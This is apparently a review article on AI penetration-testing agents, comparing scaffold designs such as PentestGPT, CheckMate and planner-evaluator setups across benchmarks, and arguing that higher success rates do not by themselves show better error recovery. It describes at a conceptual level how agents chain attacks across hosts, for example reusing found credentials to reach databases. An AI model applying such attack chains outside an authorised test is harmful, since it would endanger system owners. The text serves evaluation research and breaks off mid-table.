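# Scaffold Designs and Error Recovery in AI Penetration-Testing Agents

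## Penetration-testing agents, their scaffolds and the meaning of recovery

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system with its owner's permission. Testers use the tools and techniques of real attackers, find out how far they can get, and report the weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. Since about 2023, researchers have been building AI agents that do part or all of this work. In these agents, a large language model decides what to try and other software carries it out. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory, a control loop and sometimes other agents to work with.

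Published scaffolds often raise the share of tests that an agent completes, but why they do so is much less clear. The agent may recover more often after something goes wrong, or less may go wrong in the first place. Anyone trying to build a better agent would want to know which.

### How a penetration test proceeds

*Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a security assessment into planning, execution and post-execution. Planning sets the scope, limits and rules of engagement. Even a covert test, which the organisation's IT staff don't know about, needs upper management's permission. During execution, testers search for vulnerabilities and try to confirm them. In post-execution, the organisation acts on their findings.

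AI agents mostly do the technical work in the middle of a penetration test. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the first systems of this kind, lists five stages for this work: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation (using a weakness to get in) and post-exploitation. Post-exploitation covers whatever the tester does with the access, such as gaining higher privileges on the same machine or moving to another one, and also includes the report.

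Testers rarely follow this order straight through. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester who first looks broadly across everything that might be open to attack, then explores a promising path in depth, and keeps deciding which paths to pursue and when to give one up.

According to a definition on NIST's *penetration testing* glossary page, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one system or several, that together give more access than any of them would alone. An attack that combines vulnerabilities across several machines and subnetworks is called a multi-host attack. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax as an example. The attackers got into two web servers through a publicly known flaw. On one of them they found credentials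 (user names and passwords) in plain text, used these to get into the database servers, and took data from 48 databases.

Each stage of that attack depended on the one before it, since the attackers needed the web server to get credentials and the credentials to reach the databases. This is why early mistakes do so much harm in a multi-host attack. Singer and colleagues point out that a failed exploit keeps the agent out of one machine and also hides every vulnerability behind it. If an agent fails at the first machine, there is no way to see how it would have handled the fifth.

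### The agent loop and what scaffolds change in it

A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response. In an agent, the model proposes an action, other software executes it, and the model receives the result. This loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, gives up, or runs out of time or money. In their 2023 experiments, Deng and colleagues executed the model's suggested operations themselves and fed the results back to it, but in later systems software does this.

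Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* and found that some authors use "agent" to mean a single model with tools, while others use it for a system of planners, executors, critics and memory stores. The simplest design is the plain agent, a general coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex, which has the loop and the usual means of writing and running code but no planner, memory or team designed for security work.

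Four families of scaffold add to this loop, each in a different place:

- A planner-executor split divides the proposing step, so that one component chooses the next task and another carries it out.
- A specialist team puts a managing agent in charge of several other agents, each running its own loop in a narrower role.
- Action abstraction changes what the model can propose: it requests a high-level task, such as scanning a network, and other code turns the request into concrete operations.
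- Persistent memory keeps a record of hosts, credentials, attempts and findings outside the model's context window (the text it can take in at one time), and search control uses such a record to choose which line of attack to continue.

Real systems mix these freely. Singer and colleagues' Incalmo separates planning from execution, gives the planner a short menu of high-level tasks and keeps a database of what the agent has learned about the network. PentestGPT v2, the 2026 successor to PentestGPT, combines ready-made interfaces for 38 security tools with a memory and a search procedure. Researchers can't tell from a good overall score which component was responsible, so they need an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component and measures the difference.

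*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) separates the model's ability, the general agent loop and the scaffold made for security work, which a benchmark score can conflate. The distinction matters to the government institutes and AI companies that run such tests to judge how dangerous a model is. If most of the score comes from the model, anyone with access to the model and an ordinary coding agent has most of the capability. If most of it comes from the scaffold, testing the model with bare tools will understate what a well-equipped attacker could do with it.

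### Errors, dead ends and recovery

Some failures are low-level errors, in which the agent has a sound intention but carries it out wrongly, for example by issuing a malformed command or misreading a tool's output. In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues group these errors with missing tools and missing knowledge as Type A failures. Their Type B failures are problems with planning or with tracking the state of the attack. In these cases, the agent has adequate tools and has already used them successfully in the same run, but it might, for example, commit too early to one path or lose a password it found an hour earlier.

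An agent can reach a dead end without any error. When Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo on a network modelled on the Equifax breach, it took over a web server as planned, but the server led nowhere. The planning model then chose the other web server, found credentials there and went on to the databases. The agent had to notice that the first path was useless and take another.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' run logs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, distinguishes two responses to failure: retrying, which repeats or repairs a plan, and replanning, which changes the strategy. Recovery is different from both and means making progress again after an error or dead end by changing what caused it. A retry can achieve this if the command was the problem and the agent repairs it, but a new plan can fail to if it rests on the same false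 belief as the old one.

For the harder cases Lohrasbi and colleagues use the term "meaningful adaptation". An agent adapts in this sense when it

- changes the hypothesis it is working from,
- supplies a missing prerequisite,
- gathers evidence that could tell one explanation from another,
- changes which steps depend on which, or
- adopts a substantively different strategy.

If the agent keeps the failed assumption and changes only the syntax, tool, protocol or machine name, they count that as repetition, even if the log shows a lot of activity.

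Suppose an agent finds a password in a file and mistakes it for the administrator's, when it belongs to someone in the accounts department. The login fails. The agent tries the same password through a second remote-access tool, then a third, then with the user name in a different format. All four attempts rest on the same wrong belief, though someone skimming the log would see four different attempts. To recover, the agent would have to check whose password it was or look for another one. If the first login had failed only because the agent mistyped the machine's name, correcting the name would have been enough.

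A second try with a small change can be recovery in one run and repetition in another. Telling them apart requires judging why the first try failed, and that judgement can be wrong. Lohrasbi and colleagues have a panel of language models read the complete log and make this judgement. They treat the answers as interpretations, since nobody changed the supposed cause to see whether the run would then succeed. They count a recovery failure only when the agent had useful evidence of what went wrong and still didn't revise its hypothesis or strategy. This is a useful safeguard because it excludes cases where the agent received an uninformative error message or none.

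### Four test sets

Most of the measurements come from four collections of targets, which differ a good deal in how much room they leave for recovery.

| Test set | What the agent attacks | Size | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT benchmark | Separate practice machines | 13 machines, divided into 182 sub-tasks | Sub-tasks completed, or machines under full control |
| XBOW | Web applications | 104 tasks | Tasks solved, with no partial credit |
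| MHBench | Emulated company networks | 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts | Critical hosts or data acquired |
| GOAD | One Windows network | 5 hosts | Hosts compromised |

Deng and colleagues built the PentestGPT benchmark from machines on HackTheBox and VulnHub, two platforms for practising penetration testing, and broke the standard solution for each machine into steps, or sub-tasks. Three certified testers then attacked the machines independently, and the researchers adjusted the steps where there was more than one valid way in. Counting steps gives an agent credit for partial progress, which a pass-or-fail score does not. However, the counts are hard to compare across papers. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a 2025 review of test sets, found no common meaning of "sub-task". *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), which used the same method to build its own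 benchmark, criticised the original for leaving unclear how much the human operator contributed and when an attempt counted as a failure. The 2026 paper on PentestGPT v2 reports how many of 13 machines the agent gained full control of.

The XBOW test set comes from a security company of the same name. According to Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, the company hired several penetration-testing firms, gave them a list of vulnerability classes to cover and let them design the tasks. Each task hides a string of text, the flag, which the agent can obtain only by exploiting the application from start to finish. This makes scoring unambiguous, but an agent that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that never found a way in. The tasks are also fairly short, which leaves agents little room to go wrong and recover. Deng and colleagues put the typical length at one to three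 steps, and *Mako* (2026), a paper on another web-testing agent, counts 45 easy, 51 medium and only 8 hard tasks by XBOW's own labels.

The tasks have been public since November 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. XBOW included a marker string and asked model developers to leave the files out of their training data. Dhakal and colleagues also planted a new random flag for every run. A memorised flag would therefore fail, but a model could still use a memorised solution method.

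MHBench, which Singer and colleagues built alongside Incalmo, is the main test of multi-host attacks. An algorithm generated 30 of its networks, and the researchers designed the other 10 by hand from earlier research and public reports of real breaches. In 10 networks the agent must steal important data, and in 30 it must gain full control of important hosts. Each system gets five trials per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial, and the researchers compute three scores:

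- *Success* is 1 if the agent acquired at least one critical asset in at least one trial, and 0 otherwise.
- *Reliability* is the number of trials, out of five, in which it acquired at least one.
- *TotalAcquisition* is the number of different critical assets it acquired over all five trials, divided by the number in the network.

*Success* is a lenient measure because an agent needs to reach only one critical asset once, though the networks contain between 2 and 48. An agent can "succeed" on a network while failing in four out of five trials, so the other two scores deserve at least as much attention.

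GOAD (Game of Active Directory) began as a training lab. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a Windows network. According to Help Net Security's *GOAD* article, a penetration tester at Orange Cyberdefense known as Mayfly created the lab, partly to prepare new colleagues for their work. Mayfly's *Game Of Active Directory v2* describes a parent and a child domain (groups of accounts and machines managed together) and a separate forest (another set of domains), which let trainees practise crossing from one to another. Deng and colleagues estimate that successful attacks chain five to ten steps. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of the field, considers GOAD closer to a real company's Active Directory than the single-host or containerised alternatives. But GOAD is a single network with only five hosts, so one extra compromise moves the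 score by 20 percentage points, and a small lead could easily be luck.

Most of these experiments have no one defending the target. Singer and colleagues evaluated Incalmo without defenders, and Lohrasbi and colleagues' test network had none either. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is an exception, testing attacking agents on MHBench scenarios first without defence and then against AI defenders on the hosts. The absence of a defender matters particularly for recovery. The agent with the wrong password loses only a few minutes and some computing budget by trying it four ways on an undefended network, but on a monitored network the second or third failed login might raise an alarm and lead to the agent losing its access. Tests on undefended networks therefore probably penalize repetition less than a real company's network would.

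## Why a higher success rate does not by itself show better recovery

Penetration-testing agents with more elaborate ways of handling failure tend to score higher. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) takes this as a sign that diagnosing failures matters as much as planning in a long attack. That may be true, but the scores alone don't show it, because an agent that made fewer mistakes would also score higher.

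### A simple model

A toy model with invented numbers makes the problem easier to see. Suppose an attack needs *n* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and when it does, the agent recovers with probability *r*. Each step therefore has a probability of *e*(1 − *r*) of ending the attack, and the agent completes all *n* steps with probability

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

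With *n* = 10, *e* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, each step has a 10% chance of ending the attack, and the agent succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Halving the error rate to 0.1 or raising the recovery rate to 0.75, with the other rate unchanged, cuts the chance of a fatal step to 5% and raises success to about 60%. The rise in success alone doesn't show which change produced it.

Testing the agent on tasks of many different lengths wouldn't help. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard rate explained fairly well the results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Under a constant hazard, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would therefore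 complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord pointed out that this pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. He suggested that current agents were therefore not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The toy model also has a constant hazard, *e*(1 − *r*) per step, where *e* is the error rate and *r* is the recovery rate. The success curve determines this product but not *e* or *r* separately, so a higher success rate is weak evidence of better recovery. For example, an agent that errs on 20% of steps and recovers half the time has exactly the same success curve as one that errs on 40% of steps and recovers three-quarters of the time.

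In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that a falling one fitted better. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve can come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, provided that some tasks are harder than others, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to the 2025 paper. The curve therefore doesn't by itself show that agents get better at handling trouble as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk per step and the other half 18%. Average success is 48% at ten steps and 34% at twenty, whereas a single constant risk would have taken it from 48% to 23%. Success falls more slowly in the mixed case because nearly all of the successes at twenty steps come from the easier half, even though the risk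 within each task stays the same.

### Which errors remain

The toy model so far treats all errors alike, but a mistyped command is much easier to fix than a false belief about whose password the agent has found. Suppose the 20% error rate consists of two kinds of error. Low-level errors occur on 10% of steps, and the agent recovers from 90% of them. Wrong paths also occur on 10% of steps, but the agent recovers from only 10% of them. Overall recovery is still 50% and success is still 35%, but the effect of a scaffold now depends heavily on which errors it removes.

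| Change to the agent | Errors per step | Measured recovery | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 50% | 35% |
| Half of each kind of error removed | 0.10 | 50% | 60% |
| All low-level errors removed | 0.10 | 10% | 39% |
| All wrong paths removed | 0.10 | 90% | 90% |
| Recovery from wrong paths raised from 10% to 60% | 0.20 | 75% | 60% |

Removing every low-level error halves the error rate but raises the success rate only from 35% to 39%, because the agent was already recovering from most of those errors. The measured recovery rate falls from 50% to 10%. Removing every wrong path instead raises it to 90%. The agent's ability to recover from any given error is unchanged in both cases. The recovery rate shifts because of a selection effect. It is an average over the errors that still happen, so a scaffold can raise or lower it just by changing which errors happen.

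Recovery rates differ about as much between real errors as between the invented ones. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents running on nine language models, with a prompt that warned the agents of possible failures. The agents recovered about 81% of the time when a tool reported an error and then worked on the next try. They recovered 38% of the time when the tool reported an error and stayed broken, and less than 20% of the time when it kept returning plausible but wrong results. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can keep their access to a machine they have broken into, shows a similar pattern, in which agents did better with immediate feedback and struggled when feedback was delayed or indirect.

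Many scaffolds take over the easiest repairs. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), one of Google's agent frameworks has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, and LangChain also offers retry software. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested automatic retries with coding agents on 102 tasks, using a temporary fault in the environment where the code ran. The agents solved 49 tasks without the retries and 46 with them. The retries fired in all 102 runs, so the lack of improvement was not due to their going unused. The uncertainty is wide (from about 17 percentage points worse to 11 better), but the result fits the toy model's prediction that there is little gain from taking over repairs the agent can already make.

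In the penetration-testing experiment *The Fly That Stopped* (2026), schedulers that adapted their choice of tool to earlier results collected six times as much evidence on one error-heavy target as schedulers with a fixed order. The difference came from how the schedulers divided their actions between the working tools and one that failed every time it ran, not from better investigation. Some adaptive schedulers spent about half of their actions on the broken tool. In a later round, the researchers removed the known tool failures, and the three schedulers they compared collected equal amounts of evidence in all 15 matched cases. No scheduler captured a flag in any of the three full campaigns, so the experiment can't show how any of this would affect an attack's success.

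### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when it sees its own past errors in its context, and that showing it fewer past turns improves its performance. Preventing a low-level error may therefore help more than the table suggests, since it also keeps that error out of the context for later steps. This extra gain would still come from making fewer errors rather than from recovering better.

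Recovering from one error may also help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software, and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. But selection could explain much of the gap, because an agent that has just recovered from an error has probably met an easy type of error, and would be likely to recover from another error of that type even if it had learned nothing.

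The formula also treats every unrecovered error as fatal. In the same study, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from all of their errors, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none. The similarity of the last two figures suggests that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail. But about a fifth of the runs with unrecovered errors still succeeded, so some errors were harmless, and a scaffold that prevented or repaired those would not raise the success rate.

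A further assumption is that a failed attempt changes nothing. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business software in which a server carried out a request but the confirmation got lost. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks without this fault. When the researchers repeated the successful runs with the fault, the agents completed only 46.7%. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect, such as a second payment, in 53% of trials. The main experiment used two small open models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The mechanism also applies to penetration tests, where a failed exploit can crash its target service and a few wrong passwords can lock an account. After that, the right idea may no longer work, and *r* falls with every attempt.

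### Budgets and fresh runs

The formula ignores whether the agent needs one attempt to recover or fifty. Real tests limit time, money or actions, so the error rate also affects how often the agent recovers. Suppose that an attack needs ten successful actions and the agent may take twelve. The agent can always repair a failed action by trying again, as long as it has actions left. If 20% of its actions fail, it completes the attack 56% of the time. If 10% fail, it completes it 89% of the time. Among runs with at least one failed action, the share that still succeed rises from 51% to 83%, even though the agent is no better at repairing errors. It makes fewer of them, so it has more attempts left for each one.

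Recovering in fewer attempts also leaves more of the budget for the rest of the task. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) gave agents that run machine-learning experiments a list of patterns that had already failed. The agents recovered from 96.8% of their sequences of consecutive bugs with the list and 86.2% without it. The bigger difference was in the average number of attempts, which fell from 6.43 to 1.40 with the list. The recovery rate alone would not show most of this benefit.

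An agent can also appear to recover when it has only started again. The original toy agent, which succeeds 35% of the time, would succeed at least once in two independent runs 58% of the time, almost as often as either improved agent does in one. In five runs, it would succeed at least once 88% of the time. It would reach these higher rates without finding out what went wrong or fixing it. Fresh starts can raise MHBench's *Success* score, which needs only one good trial out of five, and pass@2, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of two runs. Repetition helps less in real runs than it would if they were independent, because the same agent tends to fail on the same tasks. Zhao notes that in METR's data, repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

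### What evidence would separate the two

An ablation can show that a component raises the success rate, but showing how takes further measurements. The simplest is the number of errors, which must be divided by the number of steps because an agent that survives longer has more chances to make them. If each run in the toy model stops at the first unrecovered error, the original agent makes 1.3 errors per run on average. Raising its recovery rate to 75% increases this average to 1.6, even though the agent is no more error-prone at each step. Halving the original agent's error rate instead reduces the average to 0.8.

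The next measurement is how often the agent recovers once an error has occurred, taken separately for each kind of error. *SecondChance* (2026) counts an error as repaired whether or not the agent goes on to complete the task, which keeps recovery separate from success. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), two agents recovered from 36% and 31% of their departures from a human's route and completed 38% and 36% of tasks. The paper treats the closeness of these figures as a sign that recovery and completion go together, but the comparison doesn't show this because the recovery figures are shares of departures and the completion figures are shares of tasks. In the toy model, a recovery rate of 50% goes with a success rate of 35% or 60%, depending on the error rate.

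The comparison also needs to use the same model and budget for both scaffolds. Duan and colleagues found that, on the tasks where all three desktop agents in their study made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%. If researchers tested a new scaffold on the newer model and the old scaffold on the older one, they would find better recovery even if the new scaffold contributed nothing.

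The best way to avoid the selection effect is to cause failures deliberately, so that every agent faces the same ones. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that agents could solve and changed something that a successful solution had relied on, such as by making a folder read-only. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of one set of original tasks and Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7%. After the changes, GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9% and Kimi-2.6 solved 74.7%. GPT-5.4-mini was clearly worse at adapting, despite its slightly higher success rate on the original tasks.

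Such an experiment still needs a control without the fault, because agents vary from run to run, and that variation would otherwise look like failed recovery. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Of the four faults in that study, only a missing tool clearly reduced agreement with a fault-free run, to 40%.

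Injected faults also have a weakness, because an agent that is good at working around a timeout may still be unable to give up a mistaken theory about the target. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) comes closer to testing this harder case. It has desktop agents take over from their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the original mistake, with no warning that anything is wrong. Agents succeeded in only 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised the error, compared with 12.2% of the rest. A similar test for penetration-testing agents would start two scaffolds from the point where an agent has mistaken the accounts department's password for the administrator's. Both would use the same model and have the same remaining budget, and the test would count how often each one recovers.

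## Comparisons of whole systems: separating planning from execution

PentestGPT, from 2023, was one of the first penetration-testing systems to separate planning from execution, and several later systems have kept some version of its task tree. Deng and colleagues designed it after watching three bare language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) attempt 13 practice machines. The models were fairly good at using individual tools and reading the results, but they forgot earlier findings. They also tended to pursue whatever had come up most recently, focusing on one service and neglecting others they had already found. Deng and colleagues based their solution on human teams, where a lead tester keeps track of the whole attack and assigns tasks to people who don't have to track it themselves.

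### The task tree after a failed operation

PentestGPT has three modules, all of which use a language model:

- The reasoning module keeps the task tree, a nested list of tasks with a status for each, such as completed, failed or to-do. After every result it updates the tree, picks out the tasks that are open and recommends the most promising one.
- The generation module breaks that task into smaller steps and turns the steps into concrete operations. It starts a new conversation with the model for each task.
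- The parsing module condenses tool output, web pages and source code before the other modules see them.

When an operation fails, the parsing module shortens the output and the reasoning module records the failure in the tree. The tree keeps its other branches, so the next task can come from a different part of the attack. In an example tree from Deng and colleagues, an attempt to guess a password has failed and two tasks on the web service remain. The generation module begins its next task without the failed attempt in its context. This probably prevents some errors, since models make more errors when their context contains earlier ones. But the generation module has no information about what went wrong unless the reasoning module includes it in the new task.

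The reasoning module also checks each update to the tree. Only the leaves (tasks with nothing below them) may change, and if the model has altered anything else, it must try again. This prevents the model from rewriting the whole history of the attack if it hallucinates, but it can also preserve a mistake. For example, if the tree wrongly records that a password belongs to the administrator and lists several login attempts below that entry, the module may mark each login as failed but may not correct the entry itself. A person can edit the tree, and Deng and colleagues thought human guidance was vital because the check would not catch every error.

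Certified penetration testers carried out the operations for the bare models. They were told to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they were clearly wrong, and to report the result without comment. But the testers used their own expertise to operate graphical tools, and then described what they had done. They also corrected instructions that would have worked in an older version of a tool, so the model never had to recover from those low-level errors. Deng and colleagues used the same experimental setting for PentestGPT, so the help doesn't obviously favour either side of the comparison. However, neither side's score measures what the software could have done alone.

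### What the 2023 evaluation measured

PentestGPT completed more of the 182 sub-tasks than the bare models did, but the gain was far larger on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

| Model | Sub-tasks, bare model | Sub-tasks, PentestGPT | Machines, bare model | Machines, PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 138 | 5 | 8 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase of 228.6% over GPT-3.5, but this compares PentestGPT on GPT-4 (138 sub-tasks) with the bare older model (42). When both use the same model, the increase is 19% on GPT-3.5 and 58.6% on GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is a little uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists 95 sub-tasks for bare GPT-4, which would make the increase 45%.

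Most of the gain with GPT-4 came from the four medium-difficulty machines, where PentestGPT completed 57 of 71 sub-tasks and the model alone completed 27. On the two hard machines, PentestGPT completed 12 of 34 sub-tasks and the model alone completed 8, and neither gained full control of either machine. Deng and colleagues explain that the hard machines require knowledge of vulnerabilities that their design does not add.

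These totals are weak evidence about recovery, especially because the tree, the prompts, the parsing and the division into separate conversations all changed at once. Deng and colleagues counted the reasons attempts failed for the bare models. Loss of context came up 74 times, wrong commands 55 times, operations that led to deadlock 45 times and misread scans 40 times. They give no such count for PentestGPT, so readers cannot tell which of these problems became rarer. They also do not report how often either system recovered after a failed operation.

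One example suggests that at least part of the gain came from avoiding dead ends rather than recovering from them. Taking over a machine called Hackable II requires combining weaknesses in two services. GPT-4 examined one service, found its weakness and never connected it with the other. PentestGPT looked at both before going deeper and noticed that they gave access to the same files, because the tree had kept it from focusing on one service too early.

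Deng and colleagues also removed the modules one at a time. PentestGPT completed 115 sub-tasks without the parsing module, 100 without the generation module and 74 without the reasoning module, which maintains the task tree. Removing the reasoning module hurt most and left the system below bare GPT-4. According to Deng and colleagues, the generation module's extra sub-tasks cluttered the context once the tree was gone. This ablation therefore measured the loss of the tree together with the harm the remaining modules did without it. The three losses add up to 125 sub-tasks, but the whole system completed only 51 more than the bare model, so the gain can't be divided among the modules by simple subtraction.

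PentestGPT was also tested on ten HackTheBox machines, with five attempts at each. It solved five of the machines at least once but succeeded in only 17 of the 50 attempts. The test included no bare model for comparison.

### Classical planning instead of a model's plan

In PentestGPT, a language model writes the plan and judges for itself whether a task makes sense yet. Classical planning, a much older branch of AI, replaces that judgement with explicit rules. The planner keeps a set *S* of known facts. Each action *a* has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts that it makes true. The action is available if its preconditions are all in *S*, and carrying it out adds its effects:

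pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*, then *S* becomes *S* ∪ eff(*a*)

Logging in to a database server, for instance, might require a reachable server and a valid password, and its effect would be access to the data. The planner looks for a chain in which each action meets a requirement of a later one. If its facts and actions allow a chain that reaches the goal, a classical planning algorithm is guaranteed to find one.

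Language models are poor at respecting preconditions on their own. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tried four models on planning problems of 2 to 30 actions and found that they ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases. They also rarely identified impossible tasks. The paper recommends adding software that blocks inapplicable actions, as classical planners already do.

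The traditional form of classical planning assumes that the planner knows everything relevant at the start and that every action has a predictable result. A penetration tester has neither advantage. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, deal with this in a system called CheckMate by leaving some effects open until the action has run. The system works in a loop:

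1. The planner checks whether the known facts already allow a route to the goal, and takes it if they do.
2. If not, it lists every action whose preconditions hold, and a language model chooses one.
3. A coding agent carries out the action.
4. Fixed rules or a language model translate the output into new facts, and the loop starts again.

If an exploit fails, it adds no fact that would allow the next stage to begin. The remaining actions stay on the list, and the planner avoids the ones it has already run, so CheckMate can move on without diagnosing the failure. It also tries to prevent low-level errors by giving the coding agent predefined actions, in which the command structure is fixed and only details such as the target's address change.

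Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications. CheckMate obtained interactive access with an ordinary user's privileges in 88% of its attempts. The strongest existing system was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues report that CheckMate improved on its success rate by over 20%. When they ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded in all three runs on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time than Claude Code using the same model.

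PentestGPT did badly in the same study, rarely getting past the initial survey of the target without human guidance. This is weaker evidence against the task tree than it seems, because PentestGPT ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and Claude Code also failed to identify an exploitable weakness on any task when Wang and colleagues switched it to that model.

Wang and colleagues describe one target in detail. CheckMate took three steps to gain full control, and Claude Code took 26 to get in. Claude Code's first scans failed because it lacked permissions, which it could have fixed with a small change to the command. Instead, it switched to other tools and wrote its own scanning programs, starting with a narrow range and gradually widening it. Later it dropped half-finished attempts and missed the most suitable exploit because it didn't connect the software version with the right known vulnerability.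 Claude Code clearly recovered badly, but CheckMate's advantage on this target came from avoiding mistakes rather than recovering from them better, since the account describes nothing going wrong in its three steps.

A comparison with simpler additions to Claude Code gives some idea of how much the planner matters. In one version, the agent kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command. In another, it could search a database of specialised security tools. Each version attempted 20 tasks three times, and all of them eventually solved every task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the median figures in a technical report under the same title:

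| System | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |
| Claude Code with a plan file | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
| Claude Code with a tool database | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |

The plan file achieved a little over a third of CheckMate's savings in both money and time, though results varied widely between tasks. Wang and colleagues credit CheckMate's gains to both its predefined actions and its classical planner, but they didn't test a version with the actions and without the planner, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. If the gains came mostly from the predefined actions, CheckMate mainly prevents low-level errors, but if they came mostly from the planner, it mainly keeps the agent off wrong paths or makes them easier to leave.

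### Adding an evaluator and a planner in turn

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built up a scaffold in stages and measured each stage on the same model, GPT-5. They used 30 of the XBOW web tasks, with three runs per task and at most 50 steps per run. The designs were:

- an executor alone, a single agent that explores, plans and acts,
- an executor with an evaluator, a second model that scores the executor's reason for each action and can send it back with comments up to three times, and
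- an executor and evaluator with a planner, which draws up an attack plan after a separate component has explored the target.

| Design | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all three runs | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
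| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |

No design solved more than 19 tasks. The additions made success more reliable on tasks the executor could already solve sometimes. On the 19 tasks that each design solved at least once, failed runs fell from 12 to 7 and then to 4. The numbers are small, and Bouchari and colleagues give no margin of error.

They conclude that the planner brought the largest improvement of any component. That is true of the number of steps, but the evaluator added five successful runs, compared with the planner's three, and cut the cost by much more. They also added the planner and the exploring component together, so the planner's separate effect is unknown.

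The evaluator seems to prevent errors more than it helps the agent recover from them. It acts before an operation runs, and without a plan it judges each proposal in isolation, so it could not notice that a login attempt was the fourth to rest on the same wrong belief. Bouchari and colleagues interpret the larger number of rejections in failed runs as a sign of a loop in which executor and evaluator go back and forth trying to correct course. On medium tasks, failed runs had about seven rejections and successful runs had three. But the failed runs were also twice as long, and the share of steps with a rejection was nearly the same, at 16% and 14%. On easy tasks, the share was lower in failed runs.

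Successful runs took about 11 steps in all three designs, so the savings did not come from faster successes. The plain executor often used its entire budget when it failed. With a planner, failed runs ended after about 40 steps on average, because the agent gave up once it had decided that the plan was wrong. Quitting early is useful if the task is hopeless, but it isn't error recovery. By a rough calculation from these averages, slightly more than half of the saving in steps came from quitting earlier and the rest from succeeding more often.

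### How a plan can help or block recovery

Without a plan, an agent can lose track of its goal even when nothing has failed. In one of Bouchari and colleagues' runs, the executor had confirmed a usable weakness by step 9, then spent several steps guessing the addresses of other pages before it returned to the weakness and captured the flag at step 22. In another, it found a way past a filter by step 31 but searched image files for the flag until the budget ran out. This run would probably have failed anyway, since the task needed a browser and none of the agents had one. A separate planner can help in such cases because it keeps the goal, and the reasons for pursuing it, apart from the details of each attempt, so the plan is preserved while the executor makes what may be several tries at a command.

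The same separation can keep a mistake in place. Whether it does depends on how much of the plan a failed action can change.

| System | What a failure can change | What tends to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
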